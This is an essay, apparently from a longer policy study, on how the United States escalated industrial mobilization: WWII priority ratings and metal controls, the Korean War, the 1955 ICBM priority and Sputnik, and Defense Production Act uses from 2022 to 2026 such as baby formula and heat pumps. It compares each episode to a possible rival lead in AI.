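German forces had already beaten Poland when the House committee cut the airplanes Roosevelt had requested, so members had some evidence of what those forces could do. They changed course after the same forces defeated France, whose army most people had considered one of the best in the world. A demonstration of military ability seems to have persuaded Congress when the ability alone had not. But the fall of France also removed an ally and put the British fleet at risk, so part of the alarm was about geography. A lead in AI might not have either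 of those effects.

### What officials left alone

Car makers kept building civilian cars throughout 1941. In May William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who helped run the Office of Production Management, got the industry to accept a 20 percent cut in production for the year beginning in August. Leon Henderson, the head of the price and civilian supply agency, wanted far deeper cuts in cars and other durable goods. In August the government announced curtailments to take effect by November 30, nearly a year and a half after the fall of France.

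The early priority orders mostly changed which customers companies supplied first. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, another chapter of the official history, describes a March 1941 order that required aluminum producers to serve defense customers first and ranked other customers behind them. Similar orders followed for copper, steel, rubber and silk. Some orders formalized what companies were already doing. The National Defense Advisory Commission's bulletin printed one such order to the International Nickel Company, which had voluntarily favored American and British defense needs until demand grew too heavy for an informal arrangement.

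Officials could be this gentle because the economy had so much slack. About 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a later history of the war economy. Factories could hire some of them to make weapons while continuing to make refrigerators. Military spending even increased civilian sales for a time, since workers with new defense jobs had money to spend.

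This approach stopped working as metals ran short. On October 9, 1941, the government restricted nonessential building, and on October 21 it prohibited the use of copper in most civilian products. Other orders limited the production of refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture. These measures began level 3 before the attack. They fell short of economy-wide control, partly because officials still lacked reliable figures for total demand for metal. The Industrial Mobilization Plan had estimated that an army of 4 million men would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years. By August 1941 the Office of Production Management put military needs at nearly a million tons.

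Even where the powers existed, several agencies shared them. Henderson's agency could decide that locomotives should get steel before other civilian products, but only the Office of Production Management could tell the steel companies to comply, and its officials disliked carrying out his programs. Henderson's staff, who pressed for less civilian production, came largely from universities and the civil service, while the production office's leaders came mainly from business. Critics accused the production office of moving slowly for fear that industry would be left with too many factories after the war.

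Roosevelt tried to settle the quarrel in August by creating the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which brought the main agency heads together under the Vice President. Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, became its executive director. Knudsen outranked Nelson as a member of the board but had to follow Nelson's instructions in running his own office. The board still made some hard decisions, such as sending aluminum to the Soviet Union over the Navy's objections, and it suggested that the Navy use another material for its ships' furniture.

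The ratings were also becoming less useful because too many orders received the top one. Suppose an official rated a tank contract A-1, the top rating, and a less urgent truck contract A-5. He might be blamed if the trucks were late, so he had good reason to rate them A-1 too. Contractors did the same when ordering their own supplies. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the result "priorities inflation." In November 1941 officials tried to fix this by splitting A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, but they later had to add higher ratings.

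The effect of all this on weapons output is visible in the War Production Board's estimates, which Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce at constant 1943 costs:

| Year | Munitions output | Compared with 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | 5% |
| 1941 | $8.5 billion | 14% |
| 1942 | $31.6 billion | 52% |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion | 92% |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion | 100% |

American arms output tripled in 1941, a large increase for a country at peace, but it was still only about a seventh of the 1944 level.

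### Why the government held back

Most Americans favored the countries fighting Germany but did not want to join them. In September 1939 the American Institute of Public Opinion asked whether the United States should declare war on Germany at once. Nine percent said yes and 88 percent said no. During 1940 the institute asked whether it was more important to keep out of the war or "to help England even at the risk of getting into the war." Support for helping England grew over the year, as did the share of people who expected the United States to enter the war.

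In another poll, support for requiring every able-bodied man of 20 to serve a year in the Army or Navy rose after the fall of France and kept rising through the summer. Congress passed the draft in September. The official history suggests that the public was probably ahead of its government on aid to Britain. That may be true of the general direction, but telling a pollster that one would accept some risk of war did not mean agreeing to go without a new car.

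Congress was more evenly divided than the polls might suggest. The draft law required only a year of service, so by the summer of 1941 the Army was about to lose many of the men it had just trained. On July 21 Roosevelt asked Congress to keep them in uniform, saying that the danger was far greater than a year earlier. Opponents replied that it was not, and that the government had promised the men they could go home after twelve months. The Senate approved the extension 45 to 30, and the House passed it 203 to 202 on August 12.

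That vote on soldiers also delayed decisions about production. Roosevelt put off reorganizing the production agencies until Congress had decided whether there would be an army to equip, and he set up the new allocations board 16 days after the House vote. A President who needs to win a difficult vote on one subject may avoid unpopular measures on another.

Many companies were also reluctant. Businessmen who had made munitions during the First World War had later faced congressional investigations, and few wanted to repeat the experience. They were more afraid of excess capacity. A company that built a shell factory in 1940 might have no buyer for its shells in 1942 if there was no war. The fear was reasonable after a decade of depression, during which the country had worried mostly about surpluses.

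Congress responded in part with better tax terms. Suppose a company spent $10 million on a plant and could normally deduct the cost over 20 years. If the weapons orders stopped after three years, it would have deducted only $1.5 million by then. A law of October 1940 let companies write off defense plants much faster, so they could recover more of the cost while the profits were coming in. At Roosevelt's insistence, Congress considered the change together with a tax on excess profits.

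The government also took over much of the risk. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal company founded in August 1940, could build a factory, own it and lease it to a private manufacturer. According to *Preparing for Defense*, public money paid for most of the new war plants, which made the long argument over tax terms less important than it had seemed. Many weapons contracts also covered a company's costs and added a fee, so the company did not have to guess what an unfamiliar product would cost to make. Critics complained that Alcoa, the main aluminum producer, was slow to expand through 1941. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered it profitable contracts with little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and its output tripled by 1943.

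Money did not entirely remove the fear of overcapacity. In June 1941 the Office for Emergency Management's official weekly bulletin, *Defense* (1941), reported that Stacy May, the government's head of production statistics, considered the country's production plans too small. In October the allocations board ordered a 10-million-ton increase in annual steel capacity, but officials and steel companies resisted while they could still hope that war would not come.

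Roosevelt had his own reason to move slowly. He did not want to hand the economy to business or the Army. The Industrial Mobilization Plan would have given one administrator more power than anyone had held in the First World War and increased the military's influence over civilian affairs. Roosevelt thought that meant giving up part of his job. He also rejected a similar arrangement that Knudsen proposed in November 1940, which would have put the main production adviser, then Knudsen himself, in charge.

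Instead of appointing a single head, Roosevelt put Knudsen in charge of the Office of Production Management together with Sidney Hillman, a union leader, and made the Secretaries of War and the Navy members of its governing council. When reporters asked why he did not want one person in charge, he replied, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." People at the time said the arrangement looked absurd, but it gave both industry and labor a reason to support the defense program while Congress was deciding on Lend-Lease. In November 1941 Roosevelt also rejected a proposal from the Secretaries of War and the Navy for a priorities committee that the armed services would have controlled.

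### After December 7

In January 1942 Roosevelt replaced the divided system with the War Production Board and put Nelson in sole charge. Few members of Congress still argued that the danger was exaggerated, and Congress passed two War Powers Acts, which let the President reorganize agencies for the war and strengthened his control over materials. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars early in the year and converted their plants to war work.

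France signed its armistice with Germany in June 1940. Economy-wide control in the United States came 19 months later, if dated from the creation of the War Production Board about a month after Pearl Harbor. Under other definitions of control, the delay could be 16 months, when the government banned copper in most civilian goods in October 1941, or 37 months, when a complete system for dividing up the main metals was in place.

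That complete system was the Controlled Materials Plan, which became compulsory in July 1943 and covered steel, copper and aluminum. Each large government user, such as the Navy or the Lend-Lease office, told the War Production Board how much metal it needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply, reduced the requests and gave each user an allotment. The users divided their allotments among their contractors, who passed numbered permits down to their suppliers until the permits reached the mills. By the summer of 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943), fourteen agencies were submitting requests. For the last quarter of that year they requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel and got about 85 percent of it, while the board expected a supply of 15.4 million tons.

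Even with full legal power and a declared war, the system did not work smoothly. Nelson soon let the Army and Navy place weapons orders without his board's prior approval, and by the spring of 1942 the old priority system had largely broken down. Early in 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman was still demanding that a single civilian agency handle all military buying, as *The Office of War Mobilization (and Reconversion)* (1996) describes.

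### Did it take an attack?

These years can be read as showing that only an attack can bring full control. Civilian car production and the division of authority among rival agencies both ended only after Pearl Harbor. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested monthly munitions figures for sudden changes in growth and found that output in almost every category began to rise faster in January 1942, the month after the attack. The exception was combat and motor vehicles, perhaps because the Army could buy trucks from existing civilian production lines without waiting for new factories.

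Roosevelt's critics also said that each step toward mobilization was a step toward war, and many of them would have resisted wartime controls for that reason alone. The official history concludes, more cautiously, that a country that has not decided what it wants to do cannot build a full war organization in peacetime without severely straining the coalition that supports the government.

In the fall of 1941, while Congress was debating whether to let armed American merchant ships carry supplies into the war zone, German submarines hit two American destroyers, the *Kearny* and the *Reuben James*. The House still gave its final approval by only 212 to 194 on November 13, and neither attack led to anything like economy-wide control. Evidently, an attack ends this kind of debate only if it is large and hard to blame on the victim's own policy.

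Restrictions on civilian industry were also growing before December. The copper ban, the limits on refrigerators and the planned cuts in car production suggest that officials were moving toward level 3 because they were running out of metal. They might have reached it in 1942 without Pearl Harbor if weapons orders had kept growing, although companies and consumers would have fought each new restriction. The attack certainly brought full control sooner, but it is harder to show that the attack was necessary for it.

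Under a second interpretation, the legal and industrial groundwork mattered most. By August 1941 Congress had authorized a defense program of about $48 billion, according to the Office for Emergency Management. The government had signed almost $10.5 billion in contracts in the second half of 1940, but very few weapons arrived that year because companies had to build the factories first. Those factories were opening when the country entered the war. Munitions production more than tripled between January and December 1941, and in November manufacturers delivered 2,200 planes. By Pearl Harbor, the agencies had experienced staffs, and the laws on priorities, allocation and plant seizure were in force.

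The official history suggests that without this head start, the landings at Guadalcanal and in North Africa might have slipped from 1942 to late 1943, and the invasion of Western Europe from 1944 to the summer of 1945. This is speculation, and the Bureau of the Budget, which produced the history, had an interest in the answer because it had helped to design the agencies it was judging. The history also acknowledges that the government set its targets for rubber, aluminum and steel far too low.

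Still, the delay between ordering a factory and getting weapons from it supports Landon-Lane and Rockoff's argument that building time may explain much of the slow start that critics blamed on weak controls. If so, some of the jump in output after Pearl Harbor came from plants that the government had paid for in 1940 and 1941. The sudden change in January 1942 suggests that the attack also mattered, because plants started at different times would not all have opened in the same month.

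Landon-Lane and Rockoff also doubt that central control deserves much credit for the later success. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory. Most historians have praised the plan, and even Paul Koistinen, whom the two economists consider one of the more moderate, thought it was of great importance as part of a larger effort. Landon-Lane and Rockoff instead compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which companies and workers responded mainly to high prices and plentiful government money. Their evidence is strong against crediting the plan, but weaker against crediting the earlier orders that stopped the production of cars and other civilian goods, since those took effect before most of the increase in output and freed factories, metal and workers for the war.

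Of the three levels, production incentives seem to have contributed most before the attack. They paid for factories that would take a year or more to build, at a time when the public would not have accepted losing its cars. Priority ratings helped those factories get materials, until officials gave the top rating to too many orders. Economy-wide control contributed least in 1940 and 1941 because most of it came later, when the new plants were already producing weapons and needed more metal than civilian industry would willingly give up.

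## Korea in 1950 and Sputnik in 1957

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the war in Korea, and within a year President Truman's officials were again dividing up the country's steel, copper and aluminum. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, President Eisenhower still had the power to allocate scarce materials to defense, but he left civilian industry alone.

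The war in Korea therefore brought back economy-wide control, but the Soviet Union's technical first with Sputnik did not. However, two years before Sputnik, Eisenhower had already given long-range missiles priority over every other defense program because he feared that the Soviet Union would get them first. The missile race had led to this milder measure without any attack, war or public announcement.

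### A warning, then a war

In late 1949 Truman learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and Mao Zedong's Communists took control of China. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. The review led to *NSC 68* (1950), a secret report dated April 7 from the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on foreign and military policy. The report's main author was Paul Nitze of the State Department.

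Nitze argued that within about four years the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs to do terrible damage in a surprise attack. He wanted the United States to build up its conventional and nuclear forces before then. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the report's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government into responding, according to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

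NSC 68 did not persuade Truman at first. He asked what its program would cost and went on planning a small defense budget. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a shrinking American lead in AI, because the United States had just lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. The loss was public and nobody seriously disputed it, yet Truman did not fund the program. But only 11 weeks passed between the date of the report and the outbreak of war, and he might have accepted part of the program in the next budget.

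North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. Truman sent American forces and asked Congress for more money and for power over industry, and by September he had the DPA. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, quotes the act's original definition of national defense, which covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense." This breadth let officials use the act to prepare for a war with the Soviet Union as well as to supply the one in Korea.

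The strongest controls came only after the war got worse. Chinese troops entered in force in November and drove the American and allied armies back. On December 16 Truman proclaimed a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization to make sure defense production got what it needed, even if civilians had to go without. In January 1951 he added another agency to set production goals, and his officials froze most prices and wages. By the middle of the year the government had revived the Controlled Materials Plan, its Second World War system for dividing up metals.

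Some of the pressure for controls came from households and companies that remembered the shortages of the 1940s and rushed to buy after the invasion. Their buying pushed up prices before the military had received much of its new equipment. A lead in AI would be less likely to start such a rush unless people expected it to cause shortages of things they wanted.

John Connor, Secretary of Commerce in the mid-1960s, told the U.S. Congress that the revived plan had given the government complete control over the distribution of steel, copper and aluminum. That puts Korea at level 3, though the controls were milder than in 1942. Carmakers received less metal but kept making civilian cars. According to the U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Defense Production Act 1950 2020*, the act needed renewal every year, and Congress limited its powers even during the war. The Supreme Court also stopped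 Truman from seizing the steel mills, despite the emergency proclamation.

The government withdrew most of these controls quickly. It ended wage and price limits in early 1953, several months before the July armistice. Connor dated the change in the metals plan to the end of the war that year. The armistice came about two and a half years after the emergency proclamation.

The increase in spending lasted longer. Defense spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, then fell after the armistice but stayed well above its old level. Much of it paid for bombers, nuclear weapons and troops in Europe, which had little to do with the fighting in Korea. In effect, the war secured funding for a large part of what Nitze had asked for. It is hard to say how much of the buildup the Soviet threat would eventually have caused without the war, but the war clearly determined when it happened.

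### Missiles first, in 1955

In the early 1950s the Air Force was slowly developing the Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union. *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes how the program sped up. By late 1952 scientists could see how to make a warhead that was both small and powerful. In February 1954 the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, proposed allowing the missile to miss by two or three miles instead of about 1,500 feet. RAND thought this and other changes could bring the Atlas into service before 1960, at least five years sooner than planned. In May the Air Force made the Atlas its top priority.

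The Air Force could not set the ICBM's priority for the rest of the Pentagon. Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, told the acting Secretary of State that the ICBM was already rated "highest priority" but that about 180 other projects reportedly had the same rating. The priority system of 1941 had broken down in much the same way. Bowie also reported an estimate that the Pentagon could save a year or more by cutting through its clearance and approval procedures.

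At the National Security Council (1955) meeting on September 8, 1955, Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, asked whether "highest priority" meant that the ICBM would override everything else. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles replied that the Secretary of Defense could order ICBM work to proceed without interference from any other priority program, unless he decided otherwise.

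Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting Secretary of State, wanted to go further. He argued that American allies stayed together largely because they trusted the United States to protect them. If the Soviet Union demonstrated a working ICBM first, he said, the effect on American foreign relations would be devastating. He wanted the government to try every possible approach, as it had in the Manhattan Project, and accept that some of the money would be wasted.

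Treasury Secretary George Humphrey saw this as the difference between a sensible program and a crash program. Quarles, whose service would build the missile, also did not want to give people a stronger case for demanding another billion dollars to try other designs. He did not expect a real solution before 1959 and still considered manned bombers the main American force.

Eisenhower was in Denver, but an aide reported his view that the proposed wording went as far as possible without getting into "a panicky or frantic state of mind." Two senators had written to urge a crash program, but Eisenhower did not want one like the Manhattan Project. He thought it would take away flexibility the Pentagon needed and might even slow the missile down.

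On September 13 Eisenhower approved a decision that made the ICBM a research and development program "of the highest priority above all others." The decision, which appears in the National Security Council's collection of its missile decisions, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960), cited known Soviet progress and warned of the gravest consequences if the Soviet Union had a usable ICBM substantially before the United States did. In December he gave the same priority to a shorter-range missile, mainly for the political and psychological effect of having one early.

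It is less certain that this priority was a DX rating in 1955, because the term appears in neither decision. The best evidence that it was comes from 1958. *Brickbat Priority*, part of a history of NASA's Project Mercury, explains that new programs needed the National Security Council's approval to join the DX list, although the council had let the Secretary of Defense decide for satellites. In December 1958 the list included Vanguard and Jupiter-C, two satellite programs that the council had named as highest priority that January. In October 1958, according to NASA, a Pentagon official invited the agency to nominate programs for the rating "commonly known as" DX.

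By 1958, "highest priority" and DX evidently referred to the same list. The ICBM probably had the DX rating from late 1955, though the Pentagon could have used some other internal ranking at first. Either way, the missile had precedence over other defense work well before Sputnik. *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting by Cutler* (1958) also dates the President's first grant of highest priority to September 1955.

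The decision largely passes the earlier test for a trigger. Fear of a Soviet lead explains why the President gave the Atlas top priority, though the Air Force would have developed the missile anyway. The decision also shows that a technology race can bring about level 2, or something very close to it, without a new emergency declaration. Truman's 1950 emergency was still formally in effect, but rated orders did not depend on it.

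The ICBM was easier to prioritize than most AI systems would be, because it was a weapon from the start, with a military buyer, a known set of contractors and parts that suppliers could deliver early. If a rival built a better general-purpose AI model, officials would worry, but they would not know from that which American program to put first.

### What Sputnik changed

In *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name*, Time reported that before Sputnik, Vanguard, the planned American satellite, was kept in a separate, low-priority program mainly because the Pentagon wanted to protect its ballistic missiles. According to *Creating a Home on the Range*, the Air Force was alarmed at having to make room for a "no-priority scientific program" at its Florida test range. Giving missiles top priority may therefore have helped the Soviet Union reach orbit first.

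Eisenhower was also trying to save money on the missiles themselves. In August 1957 he approved a plan to merge two competing intermediate-range missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, into one program. The plan also stopped production beyond what testing needed and eliminated most overtime. The Atlas kept top priority, but the Titan, a second ICBM meant as a backup, lost some of its priority. According to National Security Council minutes, Eisenhower said at a meeting that summer that the real bottleneck was "thinking out the problems" and not overtime.

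Sputnik led the administration to reverse several of these economy measures. After the Soviet Union demonstrated its missile strength in October and November, the Secretary of Defense ordered both Thor and Jupiter into production before engineers had finished developing either. In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a longer list of top-priority programs, set out in the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* (1958). He had asked for Vanguard and Jupiter-C to be added to the highest-priority group, as Goodpaster recorded in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

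The main changes before and after Sputnik were as follows:

| Date | Change in the highest-priority programs |
|---|---|
| September 1955 | The ICBM joins, for research and development |
| December 1955 | An intermediate-range missile joins on the same terms |
| August 1957 | The Titan loses some of its priority |
| January 1958 | The list includes the Atlas, Titan, Thor-Jupiter and Polaris missiles, missile defense and satellites |
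| May 1959 | Mercury and two other space projects join, and Vanguard and Jupiter-C leave |
| August 1959 | The Minuteman missile joins, and Thor and Jupiter leave |

The January 1958 list also went beyond research and development by giving the programs priority in reaching "operational capability," the point at which the military could use them. Eisenhower still wanted to decide personally how many missiles the government would buy, so priority did not let a program order as much as it liked.

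Removing programs also helped preserve the top rating's value. In March 1959, the Secretary of Defense recommended adding three space projects and dropping Vanguard and Jupiter-C, according to the National Security Council's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*.

In November 1958, NASA's deputy head asked the Pentagon to give a top priority rating to Project Mercury, which was meant to put the first American into orbit. The decision was delayed, partly because NASA's head wanted the same rating for a large rocket engine. Mercury had a lower DO rating in the meantime, and by March 1959 it was short of equipment and materials. Its main contractor warned that the lower rating would make deliveries late.

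Eisenhower approved the DX rating for Mercury on April 27, 1959, after NASA had already signed the main contract for the capsule and most of the large subcontracts. *Brickbat Priority* says the rating's greatest benefit was the prestige it gave Mercury among aerospace companies and the armed forces, which probably mattered more than NASA's new freedom to buy major items without seeking the lowest bidder.

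The council's rule for space programs allowed top priority for goals with "key political, scientific, psychological or military import," so Mercury could qualify as part of a contest for prestige even though it was not a weapon. A modern President would find it harder to use that reasoning for AI because the DPA's definition of national defense includes space but does not mention AI.

Even the highest rating could not make up for slow decisions or a lack of money. GAO found that the Thor program got its ground-test stands ten months late, partly because the Air Force and the contractor argued over who would pay for them. The Air Force had also moved the flight tests earlier, so it began flying Thors 16 months before it had tested a complete missile on the ground. Those flights had poor results. The Army tested every assembled Jupiter on the ground before flying it and got better results.

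The Titan had a similar problem. Its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so crews needed about 15 minutes to launch it. A different fuel would cut that to 30 seconds. The Air Force's missile division recommended the change in March 1959, but headquarters did not approve it until November. Air Force officials told the auditors that the main obstacle was finding about $163 million.

### Why Eisenhower refused the larger program

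A month after Sputnik, a committee of outside experts gave Eisenhower a much more ambitious plan. He had asked the committee, first led by the foundation executive Rowan Gaither, to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack, but it had expanded the study to all of American defense. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the Gaither committee's secret report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*.

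The Gaither committee wanted many more missiles, better protection for American bombers, stronger forces for limited wars and fallout shelters across the country. The program would have cost tens of billions of dollars over five years. The shelters were the most expensive item and the most likely to affect civilian industry, because building them would have required huge quantities of concrete and steel.

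Eisenhower turned down most of it, partly because of secret intelligence. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had not found a large force of ICBMs ready to fire. He could not say so publicly without revealing the flights, so the critics who thought he was complacent did not have the evidence that reassured him.

However, Eisenhower's intelligence sometimes reassured him without good reason. At the meeting in the summer of 1957 where the Titan missile program was cut back, CIA director Allen Dulles said he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile program. The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik in October.

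Eisenhower's other reasons were economic and political. In June 1957, before Sputnik, he had told the National Security Council that defense spending had to be limited to keep the economy sound. He worried about deficits and inflation, and he feared that permanent mobilization would turn the United States into a garrison state, in which preparing for war would give the government too much control over people's lives. Economy-wide controls in peacetime would have brought the country much closer to that.

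Some members of Congress accepted his judgment once they saw more of the evidence. Time's *Retreat from Pessimism* describes how Representative George Mahon first complained that the administration had not reacted boldly enough. A day later, after Defense Secretary Neil McElroy and other officials briefed his subcommittee in a closed session, Mahon said he was "frankly encouraged." The briefing could not reassure the public because it was closed, and most voters still knew of little except Soviet successes and American failures.

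The government did respond to Sputnik in other ways. In 1958 it created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, to run advanced military research, and NASA to run civilian space programs. That year's National Defense Education Act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress also voted extra money for missiles and for protecting bombers. At first these steps cost far less than the Gaither program, and none of them required civilian customers to wait for steel.

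Missile spending then grew much larger. According to GAO, the Air Force had committed about $7 billion to ballistic missiles by May 31, 1960, and was spending about $2 billion a year. GAO called the missile program the largest single military program the United States had ever undertaken. It involved more than 30 major contractors and about 200,000 suppliers. The government ran it without controls on the civilian economy, so a very large program can remain at levels 1 and 2.

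Eisenhower also had little need for economy-wide control. The country was in a recession in late 1957 and early 1958, so factories could take on more orders. Missiles depended heavily on engineers, electronics and test facilities, and the government could not get many more of those by diverting steel from carmakers.

Raw materials were plentiful too, partly because of the Korean War. The Special Stockpile Advisory Committee reported in the late 1950s that the war's supply programs and $7.35 billion in government stockpiles had virtually ended the risk of the shortages that had hampered earlier mobilizations. Eisenhower had kept using the DPA during the 1950s to enlarge the stockpile and pay for mineral exploration, and this use of level 1 had made level 3 less necessary.

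Sputnik is therefore a weaker test of political consent than it first appears. Eisenhower resisted a large program, and he might have resisted controls as well. But there was enough metal for both missiles and cars, so hardly anyone needed to propose rationing it. A stronger test would be a feared technical lead at a time when defense programs and civilian buyers were already competing for scarce goods, as they might with advanced chips.

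### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, a supposed difference that became known as the missile gap. Intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs in the early 1960s. The Air Force tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Analysts had little direct evidence of what Soviet factories were building, so many of these projections started from what the factories could build if Soviet leaders chose to.

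The numbers were far too high. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had deployed only a few ICBMs, fewer than the United States had. Soviet leaders had decided not to build many of their first ICBM, which was large, slow to prepare and hard to protect.

The photographs came from Discoverer, a program that Eisenhower had put at the top of the priority list in 1959. Discoverer was a cover for spy satellites that dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, though officially the satellites were for testing guidance and recovery. The top rating probably did as much good for Discoverer as it did for some of the missiles, because it helped the government find out whether the feared lead existed.

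General Bernard Schriever, who had directed the Air Force's missile program, insisted in Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* that "a missile gap did exist." He said the Soviet Union had been well ahead in intermediate-range missiles and at least a year ahead in its ICBM program. American tests gave him reason to worry. The first Thor fell off its launch pad, the first Atlas flight failed in 1957, and five Atlas launches in a row failed in 1959.

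The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM before the United States did, so Schriever was probably right about development. The alarmists were wrong about deployment, because the Soviet Union did not turn that early success into a large force. Officials who act on a feared lead need to know whether it is in development or deployment. A successful test is usually easier to see than a factory's production plan, so a rival's lead in development may look like a lead in usable weapons.

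Acting on the fear had drawbacks. After Sputnik, the government ordered both the Thor and Jupiter missiles into production and placed them in allied countries within a few years. ICBMs soon made both missiles less useful, but the Jupiters in Turkey became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some of the urgency was still justified, because the Soviet Union eventually built a large missile force and the United States needed weapons that could survive an attack.

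Eisenhower's caution did not prevail. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the missile gap, and after taking office he sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programs. He kept buying missiles after the photographs had shown that the gap did not exist. Public alarm had helped build support for a larger force, and that support continued after the estimates behind it were disproved. But the Berlin crisis of 1961 also raised defense spending, and some of Kennedy's advisers wanted more missiles because Polaris and Minuteman were harder to destroy than bombers.

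Eisenhower had yielded to pressure more than his reputation suggests. In December 1958 he raised the planned ICBM force from 13 squadrons to 20, and in January 1960 he raised it again to 27 and increased the number of authorized Polaris submarines from 9 to 12. Both presidents responded to the feared lead by buying more from the missile industry, without asking civilians to give up metal. Voters who wanted more missiles therefore never had to decide whether to accept fewer cars in return.

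## Baby formula, heat pumps, energy and munitions, 2022 to 2026

Presidents since 2022 have used the Defense Production Act for goods as different as baby formula, coal plants and rocket motors. Most of these uses began with a written finding that the item mattered to national defense. None came close to economy-wide control, even after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026.

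### Ratings that go unnoticed

The government doesn't announce rated orders, the most common use of the act. According to a training document from General Dynamics Mission Systems, a defense contractor, the Pentagon places about 300,000 a year, or more than 800 a day. The true number may be higher. The Defense Logistics Agency buys the armed forces everything from food to jet fuel, and it alone manages more than 300,000 rated orders, according to its paper *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*. Some of those may have been open for several years, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

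Suppliers place many more rated orders, because every subcontract for an approved program is also rated, according to *Defense Priorities & Allocations System (DPAS)* from DCMA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contracts.

A rating changes a factory's schedule only when the factory could not otherwise deliver on time, according to a summary for companies by NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors. Few people outside the defense industry therefore notice the ratings. If the circuit-board factory has spare capacity, the car company never learns that the Army's order had a rating.

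Level 2 is therefore an ordinary part of American defense buying in peacetime. If the Pentagon bought an AI system for an approved program, the order would probably get a DO rating regardless of who was ahead in AI. A new DX rating, or ratings for an industry that normally has little to do with the military, would be better evidence of alarm.

### Baby formula

The Biden administration rated orders for an industry of that kind in 2022. On February 17 Abbott Nutrition, the country's largest maker of infant formula, recalled powdered formula from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there after four infants fell ill. In the week ending May 8 the nationwide out-of-stock rate for formula reached 43 percent, according to figures from the data company Datasembly cited in Straight Arrow News' *Biden admin invokes Defense Production Act to boost baby formula supply*.

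Worried parents made the shortage worse by stockpiling, much as worried households had in 1950. In a survey of 178 families that used formula during the shortage, a fifth had at least four weeks' supply at home, according to the National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024).

On May 18 Biden signed the finding that section 101(b) requires before the government can control a material in the civilian market. He reasoned that the shortage threatened the formula supply chain, which he considered critical infrastructure because public health depended on it (White House, *Delegating Authority Under the Defense Production Act*, 2022). The act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense, so he concluded that the ingredients of baby formula qualified.

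The finding let the health secretary allocate those ingredients, deciding who could have them anywhere in the country. The administration started with a milder step, authorizing two manufacturers on May 22 to place priority orders for raw materials and consumables (supplies used up in production), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Defense Production Act Authorities* (2022). That authorization was level 2, on behalf of families rather than the armed forces.

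The finding came three months after the recall, and the first priority orders followed four days later. The legal steps evidently took little of that time.

The ratings probably contributed little to the recovery. They could help a working factory that was short of ingredients, but the largest gap in supply came from a plant that had closed over contamination. That plant reopened in early June and stopped again within weeks because of severe weather (Government Executive, 2022).

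Meanwhile the government brought in formula from abroad. On May 16 the Food and Drug Administration said it would let companies sell some products that did not meet American requirements, such as rules on the order of nutrients on a label, and it eventually cleared 29 imported formulas. The White House also began flying formula in. By June 19 those flights had carried the equivalent of nearly 13 million eight-ounce bottles, according to The Washington Times (2022), enough to feed about 108,000 babies for a month at four bottles a day. Total imports rose from around 900 metric tons a month at the end of 2021 to a peak of around 3,000 about a year later, according to National Academies data.

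The ratings, the flights and the relaxed import rules all began within a week, so their effects are hard to separate. But imports brought cans of formula to stores, whereas a rating could only move ingredients from one factory to another.

The Congressional Research Service asked whether the DPA was the right tool for a civilian shortage. It suggested that Congress might clarify the definition of critical infrastructure, which does not expressly mention food. President Trump had read food into the definition before Biden did, designating the meat and poultry supply chain as critical infrastructure in 2020 so that he could use the same title of the act.

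### Heat pumps and transformers

On June 6, 2022, less than three weeks after the formula finding, Biden signed five determinations under Title III for clean-energy goods. The Department of Energy's *President Biden Invokes Defense Production Act to Accelerate Domestic Manufacturing* (2022) lists them as follows:

- solar equipment
- transformers and other electric grid components
- heat pumps, which warm a building by using electricity to move heat in from outside
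- insulation
- electrolyzers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water), fuel cells and platinum-group metals

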